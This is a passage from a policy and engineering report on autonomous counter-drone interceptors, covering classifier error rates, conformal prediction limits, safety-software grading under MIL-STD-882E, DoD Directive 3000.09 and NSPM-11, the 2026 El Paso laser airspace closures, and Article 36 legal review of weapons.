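*AirGuard* (2026) distinguishes drones from birds by radar. Propellers turn much faster than wings beat, which leaves a pattern in the echo. The researchers simulated six types of drone and nine types of bird, and made 237,600 images from 3,600 simulated flights by adding different amounts of noise. Their network classified 99.37% of the test images correctly, from echoes lasting about an eighth of a second. That figure probably overstates its accuracy. The paper describes dividing the images, not the flights, between training and testing, and each flight had produced 66 images, so the network had most likely trained on other versions of nearly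 every test flight.

The more useful experiment left whole types out of the training. After training on only two small four-rotor drones and two birds, the network classified a six-rotor machine as a drone in 66.78% of cases. It classified a large electric aircraft from Ehang, a Chinese company that develops such aircraft to carry passengers, as a bird in 95.51% of cases and as a drone in the rest. An interceptor that ignores birds would have spared this aircraft only by luck, because the same kind of error would have made it a target if the nearest familiar class had been "attack drone".

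Replacing one of the small drones in the training set with the Ehang and the six-rotor machine solved both problems. But recognition of another small drone, which was in neither training set, fell from 99.56% to 88.35%. A wider range of training examples therefore does not guarantee better recognition of every type left out of the training set.

Small test sets can also make a classifier look safer than the evidence supports. *Deep Learning Based Multi-Level Classification for Aviation Safety* (2026) trained one network to tell 24 classes of birds and one class of aircraft apart, with 5,000 pictures in all. The network recognised all 20 aircraft in the test, but one that missed 14% of aircraft would still do so about 5% of the time. The test therefore cannot distinguish a miss rate of 1% from one of 10%.

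At long range, an image may contain too little information for any classifier to tell a bird from a drone. *AVID* (2026) pairs colour and infrared images of birds and drones, most of them 12 to 16 pixels across, and measures how much the features of the two classes overlap. If each class follows a bell-shaped distribution and both are equally common, the best possible classifier errs in at most ½*e*^(−*D*) of cases, where *D* is a standard measure of the distance between the distributions. This limit is about 18% at *D* = 1 and 7% at *D* = 2. The calculation assumes the object's location is known, but a real seeker has to find the object first.

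Finding it is often the harder task. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, from the German Aerospace Center, trained seven versions of a widely used detector on thermal video. The detector looks for drones in single frames. On a test set of about 70,000 frames, the version that missed the fewest drones still missed 42% of them, and 37% of its alarms were false. A larger version raised false alarms only 3% of the time but missed 54% of the drones. The results for this larger version depended heavily on what was behind the drone:

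| Background | Drones missed | Alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 12% | 1% |
| Sky | 22% | 3% |
| Mountains | 51% | 2% |
| Jungle | 58% | 1% |
| Buildings | 64% | 11% |
| Urban areas | 68% | 2% |

The detector also missed more of the drones that were about as warm as their surroundings (65%, compared with 38% of the rest). A working interceptor would lose fewer drones than this, because it combines many frames into a track and can keep the track even when it misses the drone in several frames. The gain is smaller than it would be if errors in different frames were independent, since a drone in front of trees tends to stay there for many frames in a row.

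Results changed far more with new cameras and places. When Lenhard and colleagues ran the same detector on footage taken from another drone and displayed in false colours, it missed 99.9% of the drones, and 98% of its alarms were false. They also compared two thermal cameras that recorded the same flights. On the second camera's footage, a detector trained on that camera scored 0.69 on a standard accuracy scale from 0 to 1, while one trained on the first camera scored 0.46. In one recording, the camera automatically adjusted its contrast and the detector lost a drone that was still plainly in view.

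*SimD3* (2026) tries to avoid such failures with artificial training images that include birds as distractors. Its improved detector did better than the ordinary one on two sets of real footage not used in training. But the transfer to real footage remained difficult, and both detectors missed drones that took up only a few pixels.

The dangerous error for a crewed aircraft is a false alarm. Lenhard and colleagues saw their detector repeatedly label aircraft as drones, in some frames while missing the actual drone. They partly attribute the many false alarms in front of buildings to this mislabelling. They do not report what share of aircraft the detector mislabelled, the figure that corresponds to the 1% in the example.

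Their results do bear on the 20%. The choice of training data affected accuracy more than the choice of network did, and all seven versions had similar weaknesses. The experiment did not measure how often two versions missed the same drone, but the results are still good reason to doubt that a second network trained on the same footage would be an independent check.

### Classifiers that can decline to answer

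A classifier whose only outputs are "drone" and "bird" must label an unfamiliar aircraft as one or the other. Zheng and colleagues recommend that a perception component instead report "unknown", which specialists call abstention, when its uncertainty is too high or it is outside its operating conditions. Abstention protects people only if the rule for firing treats "unknown" as a reason to hold fire, as a "weapons tight" order does. Under "weapons free", the interceptor may still fire at an unknown aircraft.

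Abstention causes delays and lets some attackers through. If a classifier abstains on 30 of the 100 drones in a raid, and an operator needs ten seconds for each, the operator is busy for five minutes. A designer therefore has to decide how much uncertainty should make the classifier abstain. A raw confidence score is a poor guide because it can be high for a misidentified object.

Conformal prediction sets that limit with a mathematical guarantee. Engineers collect examples that the classifier has not trained on, such as 999 images of crewed aircraft, and record the score it gives to "crewed" for each. They then take the tenth-lowest score as the limit. If that score is 0.04, "crewed" remains a possible answer for any object that scores 0.04 or more, and the interceptor may fire only at objects that score lower.

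If a new crewed aircraft comes from the same source as the 999, its probability of falling below the limit is guaranteed to be at most 1%. This is because it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and only ten of those places are below the limit. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is bad. A bad classifier gives some crewed aircraft very low scores, which pushes the limit down until hardly any drone falls below it, so the aircraft remain protected but the interceptor rarely fires.

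The whole argument depends on the examples and the new case coming from the same source. Mathematicians call this condition exchangeability, which means that the order in which the examples and the new case arrive does not affect their probability. The condition fails if the army replaces the camera, moves the battery from the coast to a city, or fights in winter with a limit set in summer. It also fails for a paraglider if all 999 examples were aeroplanes and helicopters. The calculation does not detect these failures, and the true rate may then be 1% or 50%.

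The guarantee is also narrower than it sounds in several other ways:

- **It is an average.** If engineers set one limit for all kinds of objects together, and only one object in 100 is crewed, the system can be wrong about every crewed aircraft and still be right 99% of the time. Setting a separate limit for crewed aircraft avoids this, but rare types can still do much worse than the average crewed aircraft.
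- **It covers one look.** If the software tests 25 frames and fires as soon as one falls below the limit, the risk for that aircraft can be as high as 25%.
- **It does not give the share of wrong shots.** That still depends on the base rate, as it does with the firing threshold, so over a quiet city most of the objects below the limit could be crewed aircraft.

Zheng and colleagues mention recent work that puts conformal limits, and the conditions under which they hold, into the specification between a neural network and the software that checks its output. They belong there because a monitor can then disable firing when a condition it can measure, such as the camera model or the temperature range, no longer applies. The monitor cannot do this for conditions missing from the specification.

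### Veto, penalty or approved list

Designers can place a rule such as "spare crewed aircraft" outside the learned component, inside it, or with a person.

| | Separate veto | Penalty in training | Human-approved target list |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it works | Monitor blocks any shot that breaks the rule | Training punishes wrong shots, so the model learns to avoid them | Weapon may attack only the tracks a person has approved |
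| What engineers can verify | That the rule holds for the data the monitor receives | Only how often the model broke the rule in tests | That the weapon stays with an approved track |
| An unfamiliar aircraft | Spared if the rule needs no recognition, or if "unknown" blocks the shot | Unpredictable | Spared if the person notices something odd |
| Main cost | Some attackers get through | No firm limit on behaviour | Operator time |

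Hobbs and colleagues describe two usual options for safety in reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. Developers can change the rewards so that the software avoids risk, or put a "shield" around it that blocks unsafe actions even while it is learning.

Unlike a veto, a penalty improves the model's recognition. A model penalized heavily for each airliner it attacks will learn the features that distinguish airliners. But the penalty applies only to examples in the training data, so a model trained without paragliders is never penalized for attacking one. The size of the penalty is also a guess that is easy to get wrong. Nallur discusses a humanoid robot that scored the predicted results of its actions, with large negative scores for harming people, and notes that a small slip in the code could have reversed its priorities.

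A veto is much stronger for rules about position, time and height. For rules about recognition, it is only as accurate as the label it receives, but engineers can at least inspect it and replace the classifier without changing the rule. In February 2026 the YFQ-44A, an American combat drone, switched mid-flight between Hivemind and a rival company's software, according to Mako. If armies change the software that flies and chooses targets this readily, the rules that must not change should be in a separate component. Designers can also combine the two methods, using a penalty to make violations rare and a veto to stop those that remain.

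The third design leaves recognition to a person. Mako describes both companies' drones as working this way, with software that proposes attacks and an operator who has to authorise lethal force. Mako calls this "human on the loop", although by the usual definition it is "in the loop". A monitor can easily enforce a list of approved tracks, as long as neither the track nor the seeker switches to another object.

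The human operator is a second check, and adds less protection when they make the same errors as the classifier. If the operator's picture comes from the same camera as the classifier's, or the screen already displays the word "hostile", the operator will tend to misidentify the same aircraft as the software. The Patriot crew who fired at the Tornado were in much the same position. An operator adds the most protection when they have information that the classifier lacks, such as an airport's departure times.

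## Certification and permission to fire

An autonomous interceptor needs three approvals before it can be stationed near an airport. Engineers must accept that it is safe and works, defence officials how much it does without a person, and whoever controls the airspace that it may fire there. Alongside these approvals, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires member states to review the weapon's legality. Once the interceptor is in place, an operator who has the airport's departure times can refuse a shot that the software proposes.

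The approving offices work from different evidence, and approval from one does not bind the others. In February 2026, American officials used a laser near El Paso, Texas, with the Pentagon's permission but reportedly without the aviation authority's. The authority then closed the airspace over the city of nearly 700,000 people.

### Grading software by what it controls

American military engineers follow MIL-STD-882E, a system-safety standard from 2012. They list the ways a system could hurt people, rate the severity of each and estimate its probability. For a valve, they can take the probability from failure records. Software doesn't wear out, and a mistake in it causes harm whenever the wrong input arrives, so its past record is a poor guide. The standard therefore grades software by how much control it has over the hazard:

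- **Autonomous:** the software controls the hardware, and nothing can step in before an accident.
- **Semi-autonomous:** an independent safeguard has time to step in, or the software displays information on which an operator must act at once.
- **Redundant fault-tolerant:** something else has to complete the software's command, and several independent safeguards cover each hazard.
- **Influential:** the software informs an operator's decision, but avoiding an accident does not depend on the operator acting on it.
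- **No safety impact.**

Engineers combine this grade with the severity of the accident to get a level from 1 to 5. Level 1 demands the most work.

| Control over the hazard | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault-tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

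At level 1, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and test in depth for safety. At level 2 they may leave out the code analysis, and at level 3 the design analysis too. At level 4 they only have to test. If a team skips the level 1 work, it must rate the remaining risk as high, but a senior acquisition official may still accept that risk.

Shooting down an airliner would be catastrophic, so software that fires by itself is at level 1 whether or not an operator has time to stop it. A classifier that only puts a label on a screen is also at level 1, rather than the level 3 given to influential software, if the crew has six seconds and no other information. The crew will act on the label, which makes the classifier semi-autonomous. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado over Kuwait were in this position.

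Adding one independent monitor around a classifier changes its grade from autonomous to semi-autonomous, but if an accident would be catastrophic, the classifier stays at level 1. Only several independent safeguards move it to the less strict level 2, and two camera networks trained on the same footage would hardly count as independent.

This process suits fixed rules because an engineer can trace "do not fire into the corridor" from the written requirement to the code that enforces it, and can test positions just inside and outside the boundary. A neural network's code reveals almost nothing about which aircraft the network will mistake for a Shahed, and MIL-STD-882E has no separate method for analysing what the network has learned. A team can therefore complete all the code analysis for level 1 and still know little about this hazard.

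### Evidence about training data

Civil aviation regulators have done more to work out what should replace code analysis. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its replacement "learning assurance". Under its 2024 guidance, a developer defines the conditions in which the model will operate, such as weather, altitude and the kinds of object it will meet, then must show that the training data cover those conditions and that the model performs well on separate data from the same conditions. For an interceptor's classifier, this would mean either including paragliders in the data or keeping the weapon away from places where people fly them.

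The guidance covers only software that assists people or works with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. It also assumes that the developer trains the model and then freezes it before use. In November 2025, EASA proposed turning this approach into formal specifications.

The standards bodies EUROCAE, in Europe, and SAE, in the United States, have been writing a joint standard for certifying learned components in aircraft, designated ED-324 and ARP6983 respectively. By the end of 2025 they had circulated drafts but no final text, so airlines and aircraft makers still had no agreed way to certify such components, which armies had long been putting into weapons.

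None of this civil work covers the choice of targets. It also doesn't have to account for an enemy who studies the classifier and paints a drone to defeat it, because the hazards an airliner's camera faces, such as fog, don't adapt to the system.

Britain's Ministry of Defence published the first part of its rules for its own AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. The rules make a senior officer in each defence organisation responsible for AI and require teams to manage ethical and safety risks from a system's design to its disposal. These duties add to the ministry's existing safety rules, which require a project team to write a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment".

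The last few words of that definition matter for interceptors because a classifier that is right about nearly every alarm at the front can be wrong about most of them over a quiet city. A safety case for the front should therefore not count as one for the city. JSP 936 sets no minimum accuracy for classifiers, so the people who accept the safety case decide how many mistakes are tolerable.

### When developers retrain the model

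Developers keep retraining interceptor software because the enemy keeps changing its drones. If an officer changes one limit in a fixed rule, engineers can list the tracks that the software will now treat differently. But retraining a neural network can change its output for any object, as the *AirGuard* experiments showed.

Strictly, an approval based on tests of the old model is therefore not evidence about the new one. Suppose engineers want 95% confidence that a classifier mistakes fewer than one crewed aircraft in 100 for an attacker. They have to test it on 299 crewed aircraft without a single mistake, because a model that erred once in 100 would get through that many with a probability of

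0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05

To show that an interceptor's model makes fewer than one mistake per 1,000 crewed aircraft, developers need to test it on recordings of about 3,000 of them. They have to repeat the test whenever they retrain the model. They can reuse the same recordings for a while, but if they keep adjusting the model until it passes, it may be learning to recognize those 3,000 aircraft rather than crewed aircraft in general.

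The main American rules on certification and permission to fire are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). After a weapon's first operational tests, any further change must go through "appropriate" testing to ensure that it has not degraded critical safety features. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), this requirement covers changes that come from machine learning. The directive also requires tests to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the software on new data to correct unwanted behaviour.

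A programme office has to satisfy both demands. An update that teaches the classifier to recognise a new Russian drone may save lives immediately, but testing what else it changed could take weeks. The word "appropriate" leaves the balance to the testers. A designer can make their job easier by keeping the no-fire corridors and height limits in a separate component. Retraining the classifier then leaves them unchanged, so the earlier evidence about them still holds. However, retraining can invalidate the evidence that the system recognises a light aircraft.

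### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09 is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. Its stated purpose is to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements, defined as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. The definition also includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage, so it covers harm to people from falling wreckage as well as attacks on the wrong aircraft.

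The directive requires developers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while keeping the weapon able to do its job. It does not require the lowest possible risk, since a weapon could achieve that by never firing. It gives no figure for an acceptable level, but makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for setting minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

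The under secretary oversees the writing of "concrete, testable requirements" for a weapon's non-AI software. Requirements for the AI must also be concrete and testable, but they have to implement the department's ethical principles, such as being "reliable" and "governable". A requirement to stay out of a corridor is easy to test, but a requirement to be reliable becomes testable only after somebody has decided how reliable the AI must be, against which objects and in what weather.

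Weapons of both kinds have to go through realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. Their controls must show operators which actions the system will take and which are left to them, and operators need clear procedures for switching functions off. Every weapon also needs a legal review.

Some autonomous weapons also need a senior review. Three of the Pentagon's highest officials must approve such a weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. Before development, the officials must verify that the weapon's design and intended use account for "risks to non-targets", which is the directive's most direct requirement concerning everyone an interceptor is supposed to spare.

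That question does not arise for most interceptors. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that attack materiel (equipment as opposed to people) to defend a crewed ship, vehicle or aircraft, or an installation with people in it, against attacks that are time-critical or come in overwhelming numbers. This exemption includes weapons linked to a base by a network, so the weapon need not be at the base it defends. Other exemptions cover the defence of uncrewed vehicles, weapons whose operator chooses each target, and devices such as jammers that apply non-lethal force to equipment.

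Applied to several kinds of interceptor, the rules give these results:

| Use | Senior review |
|---|---|
| An operator picks one Shahed, and the software flies the interceptor to it | No, if the weapon has no mode meant for autonomous use |
| A warship's gun fires at incoming missiles by itself, and a sailor can stop it | No |
| Interceptors patrol near a staffed base and attack any Shahed in a raid, and an operator can stop them | Probably not |
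| The same patrol, designed so that nobody can stop it | Yes |
| Supervised interceptors hunt enemy drones with no base, ship or vehicle to defend | Yes |

The system in the third row is an autonomous weapon even though it attacks only one kind of drone. Under the directive, an operator can select a particular flight of aircraft as a group, but a general type such as "any Shahed" is too broad to count as the operator's choice.

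The approval an interceptor needs depends largely on how its owners intend to use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that armies field some weapons as semi-autonomous by policy alone, although the weapons could select targets themselves. Two identical interceptors could therefore go through different approval processes because their instructions differ. Commanders must get specific approval before they use or modify an exempt weapon outside the terms of its exemption, but an operator may be able to change its mode in seconds.

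The situation in the fourth row can also arise by accident. An operator-supervised weapon is *designed* to let a person end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. If jamming cuts the link to an interceptor drone, its design has not changed, but for the moment nobody is supervising it. The directive's general rules then matter more than the exemption, and they require the drone to stay within the time and area its commander intended or break off.

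### The missing update

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), on the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies, on 5 June 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also put the deadline in early September. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum calls for annual reviews after that to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command.

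No updated directive had appeared publicly by early December, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon's website for directives still carries the January 2023 text. Officials may have finished a revision without releasing it. If so, Congress should know, because the defence secretary must notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it, according to the Congressional Research Service.

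The law firm Crowell & Moring expected the update to change American policy on autonomous weapons, perhaps radically. Just Security's analysis argued for a smaller change, mainly a clearer account of how closely an operator must define a group of targets. The directive does not settle whether a swarm sent to attack one formation may pursue its members if they scatter before the swarm arrives. The same uncertainty applies to an interceptor sent against a group of drones when the drones split up and one crosses a civil air route.

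The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an unofficial copy of the law, Congress now requires the department to tell the defence committees about any waiver within 30 days. The notice must give the waiver's rationale and expected duration and describe the weapon.

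Congress will learn little about interceptors from that notice. A weapon covered by the defensive exemption does not need the senior review, so there is no waiver to report. The department's annual report on lethal autonomous weapons might mention such systems, and the same law adds legal reviews to the report's required contents.

### Delay as a recorded risk

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has pushed the Pentagon's reviewers to move faster on weapons against drones. A memorandum of 28 September 2026 requires officials to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). It also calls for a single process that would cut the time needed to approve the security of tested systems' software from months to days or weeks.

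*Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a corrected version of the guidance, dated 5 November, that gives more detail on procedure. Officials have to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone group. Military organisations send their completed legal reviews to the department's top lawyers through the task force's legal adviser. The corrected version also drops a sentence about who would help coordinate a "fielding review". The Pentagon did not explain the changes to Vincent.

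The reported parts of the memo require an official who turns down a laser because airliners pass behind its targets to report a risk of inaction to the task force, but they don't require an official who approves it to record a "risk of action". Officials who want to avoid trouble will therefore tend to approve, although the ordinary safety reviews remain. Recording the risk of inaction is still sensible, because the formula for when to fire counts the harm of letting an attacker through as much as the harm of a wrong shot, and a reviewer who looks only at accidents will approve too little.

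Under the September memo, the task force also keeps shared hazard assessments and approved safety measures for all safety reviews of counter-drone weapons. This could make the reviews better as well as faster, because every base would learn of a fault found at any one of them. But reviewers might apply an assessment to a place it does not fit. A correct assessment of the danger from a laser's beam at a desert range is of no use for an airport ten kilometres away, and the share of alarms that are correct can differ even more between two places than the danger from the beam.

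### Shooting at aircraft in peacetime

In peacetime, most objects in the sky are civilian, and the law by default bans the use of weapons against civil aircraft. States wrote this ban into the Chicago Convention as Article 3 bis in 1984, the year after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner and killed all 269 people on board. The article also forbids states to endanger the people on board an aircraft they intercept, though a state may still order an intruding aircraft to land. It does not change states' rights under the UN Charter, including self-defence against an armed attack. The United States has not ratified the article but accepts the rule.

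The article protects civil aircraft but not military ones, so it does not prohibit shooting down a Shahed. Lawyers disagree about whether it also covers civil drones. The Chicago Convention treats pilotless aircraft as aircraft, which suggests that it does. But the ban was meant to protect lives on board, and governments routinely allow their police to bring down civil drones. The practical question for an interceptor is whether anybody is on board.

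In 2006, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner about to be used as a weapon. The court reasoned that the state would be using innocent passengers as mere objects to save others. It did not see the same objection to shooting at an unmanned aircraft, or at one carrying only the attackers. An automated battery that followed this ruling would need a hard constraint against firing on any aircraft with uninvolved people aboard, even when it calculated that firing would save more lives.

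Countries closer to Russia have recently made it easier to fire. In September 2025, Lithuania's parliament widened the army's power to shoot down drones that enter the country's airspace without permission. A Romanian law of 2025 lets the armed forces destroy intruding drones, and crewed aircraft as a last resort. That September, two Romanian F-16s followed a Russian drone near the Ukrainian border. Defence Minister Ionuț Moșteanu said the pilots had been close to shooting it down but weighed the danger to people below and held fire. Although the law permitted the shot, the pilots still had to decide whether to take it. If Romania automated such an engagement, engineers would have to write that judgement into the software or leave it with a person.

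European states must also follow the European Convention on Human Rights, under which the authorities in peacetime may use lethal force only when it is "absolutely necessary", a stricter test than the wartime rule of proportionality. A commander who could protect an empty warehouse only by dropping wreckage on a street would find it very hard to meet that test.

Europe regulates the equipment itself much less. The EU-funded project COURAGEOUS developed a common way to test counter-drone systems in standard settings such as a prison, an airport and a stadium. The European standards body CEN published the method in 2024 as CWA 18150, a voluntary workshop agreement that ranks below a full European standard. The method lets a buyer compare how often two systems miss drones or raise false alarms in the same setting, which is useful because a detector's accuracy varies greatly with the background.

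CWA 18150 covers detection, tracking and identification, but not what happens when the system then jams the drone or an interceptor hits it. Even excellent test results therefore give no evidence about wreckage or about whether an interceptor's seeker could switch to another aircraft. A police force that buys the whole system has to find that evidence elsewhere.

### The laser near El Paso

Late on 10 February 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered the airspace over El Paso closed for ten days, but reopened it within hours. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed an incursion by a Mexican cartel's drone and wrote that the threat was over. Representative Veronica Escobar, whose district includes El Paso, said this was not what Congress had heard.

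Unnamed officials gave reporters a different account, in which the Pentagon had let Customs and Border Protection use a high-energy laser against a suspected cartel drone that now appeared to be a party balloon, according to Boise State Public Radio's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026). ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon laser* (2026) also traced the closure to a clash between agencies over the laser, and one of its sources called the object a balloon. Sources told the German broadcaster DW that the FAA and the Pentagon had planned talks on 20 February about the laser's risks to air traffic, but the Army went ahead without FAA approval.

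The balloon is the least certain part. *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by OPB, describes the same firing as one that "did not hit a target". Both accounts could be true if officials do not count a balloon as a target, or one of them may be wrong. In June, a New Mexico congressman was still asking for an official report on the closure (Lopez, *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report*, 2026).

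On 26 February a laser was fired again, and this time the military shot down a drone belonging to the border agency. Officials had thought the drone "seemingly threatening" (Funk and Toropin, 2026, *US military uses laser to take down CBP drone, lawmakers say*). The FAA closed more airspace, around Fort Hancock, about 50 miles southeast of El Paso. The laser's crew did not recognise the drone, although it belonged to another arm of the same government working on the same border. The border agency could have registered its flights with the Army using only a shared list and a telephone.

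Public accounts do not describe software choosing the target in either case, so they are evidence about permission, not about learned classifiers. The laser had apparently worked, at least the second time, and the Pentagon had approved its use, but the third approval was missing. The FAA protected airliners from the beam by closing the airspace, but the closure also harmed other people. Medical evacuation flights had to divert to Las Cruces, about 45 miles away, according to El Paso's mayor, who said nobody had coordinated with the city or its hospitals.

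In March, the Pentagon and the FAA agreed to test the laser in New Mexico (Ding, 2026, *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico*). The FAA later completed a safety assessment and restricted flights along the southern border. Military officials told CBS News in September that the laser had brought down 11 drones in less than two weeks and that drone activity at the border had fallen by 75%. *Army Says Border Laser Cut Drone Activity 75%* (Ryan, 2026) also gives the figure of 11. Neither figure shows how many of the 11 drones belonged to smugglers. Drone activity could also have fallen because ranchers and hobbyists stopped flying near the laser.

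### The November agreement

The US Departments of Defense, Transportation, Homeland Security, Energy and Justice signed an agreement on 9 November 2026 meant to prevent a repeat of the El Paso incident. The FAA will "quickly review" proposed counter-drone systems, assess their safety risks and recommend ways to reduce them, according to the official release cited in *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (Vincent, 2026). If the FAA thinks these steps are not enough, it can take its own protective measures, including restricting airspace.

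The agencies did not publish the agreement, so its exact terms are unknown. The release mentions no power for the FAA to forbid a system. If the FAA has no such power, its last resort is to close the airspace to other aircraft, as it did at El Paso. A closure protects aircraft whose pilots know about it and makes each alarm more reliable. It does not help people on the ground, and it forces ambulance helicopters to fly longer routes.

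The agencies say they want to protect aircraft operations and navigation equipment. Engineers can mostly control side effects of this kind with measurements and fixed limits. They can calculate how far a laser remains dangerous, or measure how strongly a jammer disturbs satellite navigation along an approach path, and then forbid certain directions and power levels. The agencies have not publicly described a comparable test of whether a system can tell a hostile drone from a harmless one.

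That second question affects many people. Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026) reports that more than a million drones were registered with the FAA in December 2024 and that most flights are legal. With so many flights, even a learned classifier with a low false-alarm rate would flag many harmless drones. The threat is real too. Officials quoted in Newsroom America's *Five Federal Agencies Expand Counter-Drone Effort to Protect U.S. Airspace* (2026) accused five men arrested that summer of planning to use drones with explosives around a White House event.

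Permission to fire can also depend on the site. The DoD Inspector General (2026) examined which American bases come under section 130i, the law that allows the military to act against drones within the United States. The law applies to facilities with certain missions, such as missile defence, air defence or weapons testing, and officials drew up a list of covered sites in 2018. An interceptor may therefore have permission to fire when stationed at one base but not at another, even with the same software and safety approval.

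### Is lighter review justified for defence?

The Pentagon has good reasons to exempt defensive systems from senior review. An incoming missile is a military objective by nature, and a ship's crew may have seconds to stop it. Sailors have used Phalanx for decades, so reviewers know its behaviour far better than that of a new hunting drone. People can die if drones fly over a base while it waits for three busy officials to approve a defensive system. An exempt weapon still has to pass a safety analysis, realistic tests and a legal review.

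The objection is that the exemption's conditions describe the target, the attack, the thing defended and the operator, but not who else is nearby. A gun that defends a destroyer in the open ocean qualifies, and the same gun beside an airport might too. The word "materiel" describes only the intended target, although the directive's purpose is to prevent harm to anything else.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fired in self-defence at what looked like an incoming missile. On paper this was an engagement of materiel under time pressure, which the exemption covers, but it killed two airmen. Limiting the exemption to materiel does little to protect crews in general, because an aircraft is materiel even when there are people inside it.

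Three officials reading a file in Washington would not have found a transponder without power in Kuwait, so defenders of the exemption can argue that a senior review would probably not have saved the Tornado. But the broad criteria for identifying missiles were in the software before the war, and a reviewer who asked how the design accounted for friendly aircraft without a working IFF might well have noticed them.

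Under the general rules, the armed services must watch for changes in a weapon's surroundings that call for new tests, even if the weapon is exempt from senior review. A weapon that has passed senior review must also go through it again if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially. But the services can retrain an exempt interceptor's classifier, lengthen its list of targets and move it to a city without senior review, as long as it still defends a staffed site under supervision.

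The Pentagon would do better to move the check on "risks to non-targets" out of the senior review and have the engineers and testers who already examine autonomous weapons apply it to all of them. Ending the exemption would be clumsier, because it would send every ship's gun to the same three senior officials. The check would take a page for a gun at sea, but for an interceptor with a learned classifier over a city, the engineers and testers would have to show what else flies there, how often the classifier mistakes it for an attacker, and which fixed limits still hold when it does. The Pentagon could make this change in the update it already owes.

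## Legal review of learned targeting under international humanitarian law

An interceptor exempt from senior review at the Pentagon still needs a lawyer's approval, and in most countries a treaty requires this legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". Safety engineers estimate how often the interceptor will attack the wrong aircraft, and the legal reviewer has to decide whether the state may use it despite those mistakes, and on what conditions.

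### What Article 36 requires

More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, but few seem to carry out its duty to review new weapons. *Artificial intelligence and the article 36 legal review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct such reviews. States usually keep their reviews secret, so the true number may be higher, and outsiders can't judge how thorough the reviews are.

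This poor record is one obstacle to treating Article 36 as customary law, which would also bind states outside the Protocol. Another is that only two states outside it, Israel and the United States, are known to review weapons, and neither has accepted a legal duty to do so. Buchan, a professor of international law at Reading, still finds a narrower duty for every state in the Geneva Conventions, whose first article requires states to "ensure respect" for international humanitarian law (IHL). Under that duty, a state must check a weapon against IHL before fielding it, but need not check it against other law or while still studying the idea.

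Article 36 covers any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". Buchan treats Iron Dome as one weapon system because an unbroken chain of steps leads from identifying a rocket to firing at it. By the same reasoning, an interceptor's radar, learned classifier and hard constraints all belong in a single review. A classifier that only labels tracks for a crew would probably still need a review as a "means" of warfare, even if the government calls it a display aid, because it helps people choose targets.

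The duty to review a weapon begins when a state starts to study it, and reviewers usually examine it more closely as the project advances. A buyer must do its own review even if the seller's government has already approved the weapon. This also makes practical sense for a learned classifier, because a model that made few mistakes over the Ukrainian front may make many more in the buyer's airspace, among gliders and police helicopters.

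Reviewers check whether the weapon complies with all the international law that binds their state, not only IHL. If the state plans to use an interceptor near an airport in peacetime, the relevant law includes the Chicago Convention's ban on using weapons against civil aircraft and, in Europe, the right to life. Article 36 does not require reviewers to judge whether the weapon is ethical or worth its price.

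Legal reviewers judge a weapon in its normal or expected use and ignore possible misuse. They would not reject a rifle, for example, because a soldier could shoot a prisoner with it. Normal use is harder to define for an interceptor. Jamming, dead transponders and operators with six seconds to decide are normal in war, so reviewers have to consider them, but an officer who deliberately deletes a no-fire corridor is misusing the weapon. If the army intends to move the battery between the front and a city, both places count as expected use, and reviewers need evidence from each.

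### How the United States reviews weapons

The United States reviews new weapons as a matter of policy, and has said that it does not regard Article 36 as customary law. Under the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, reviewers ask three main questions: whether the weapon's intended use is calculated to cause superfluous injury, whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a class that the law specifically prohibits. If the weapon passes, they consider whether any legal restrictions apply to its use.

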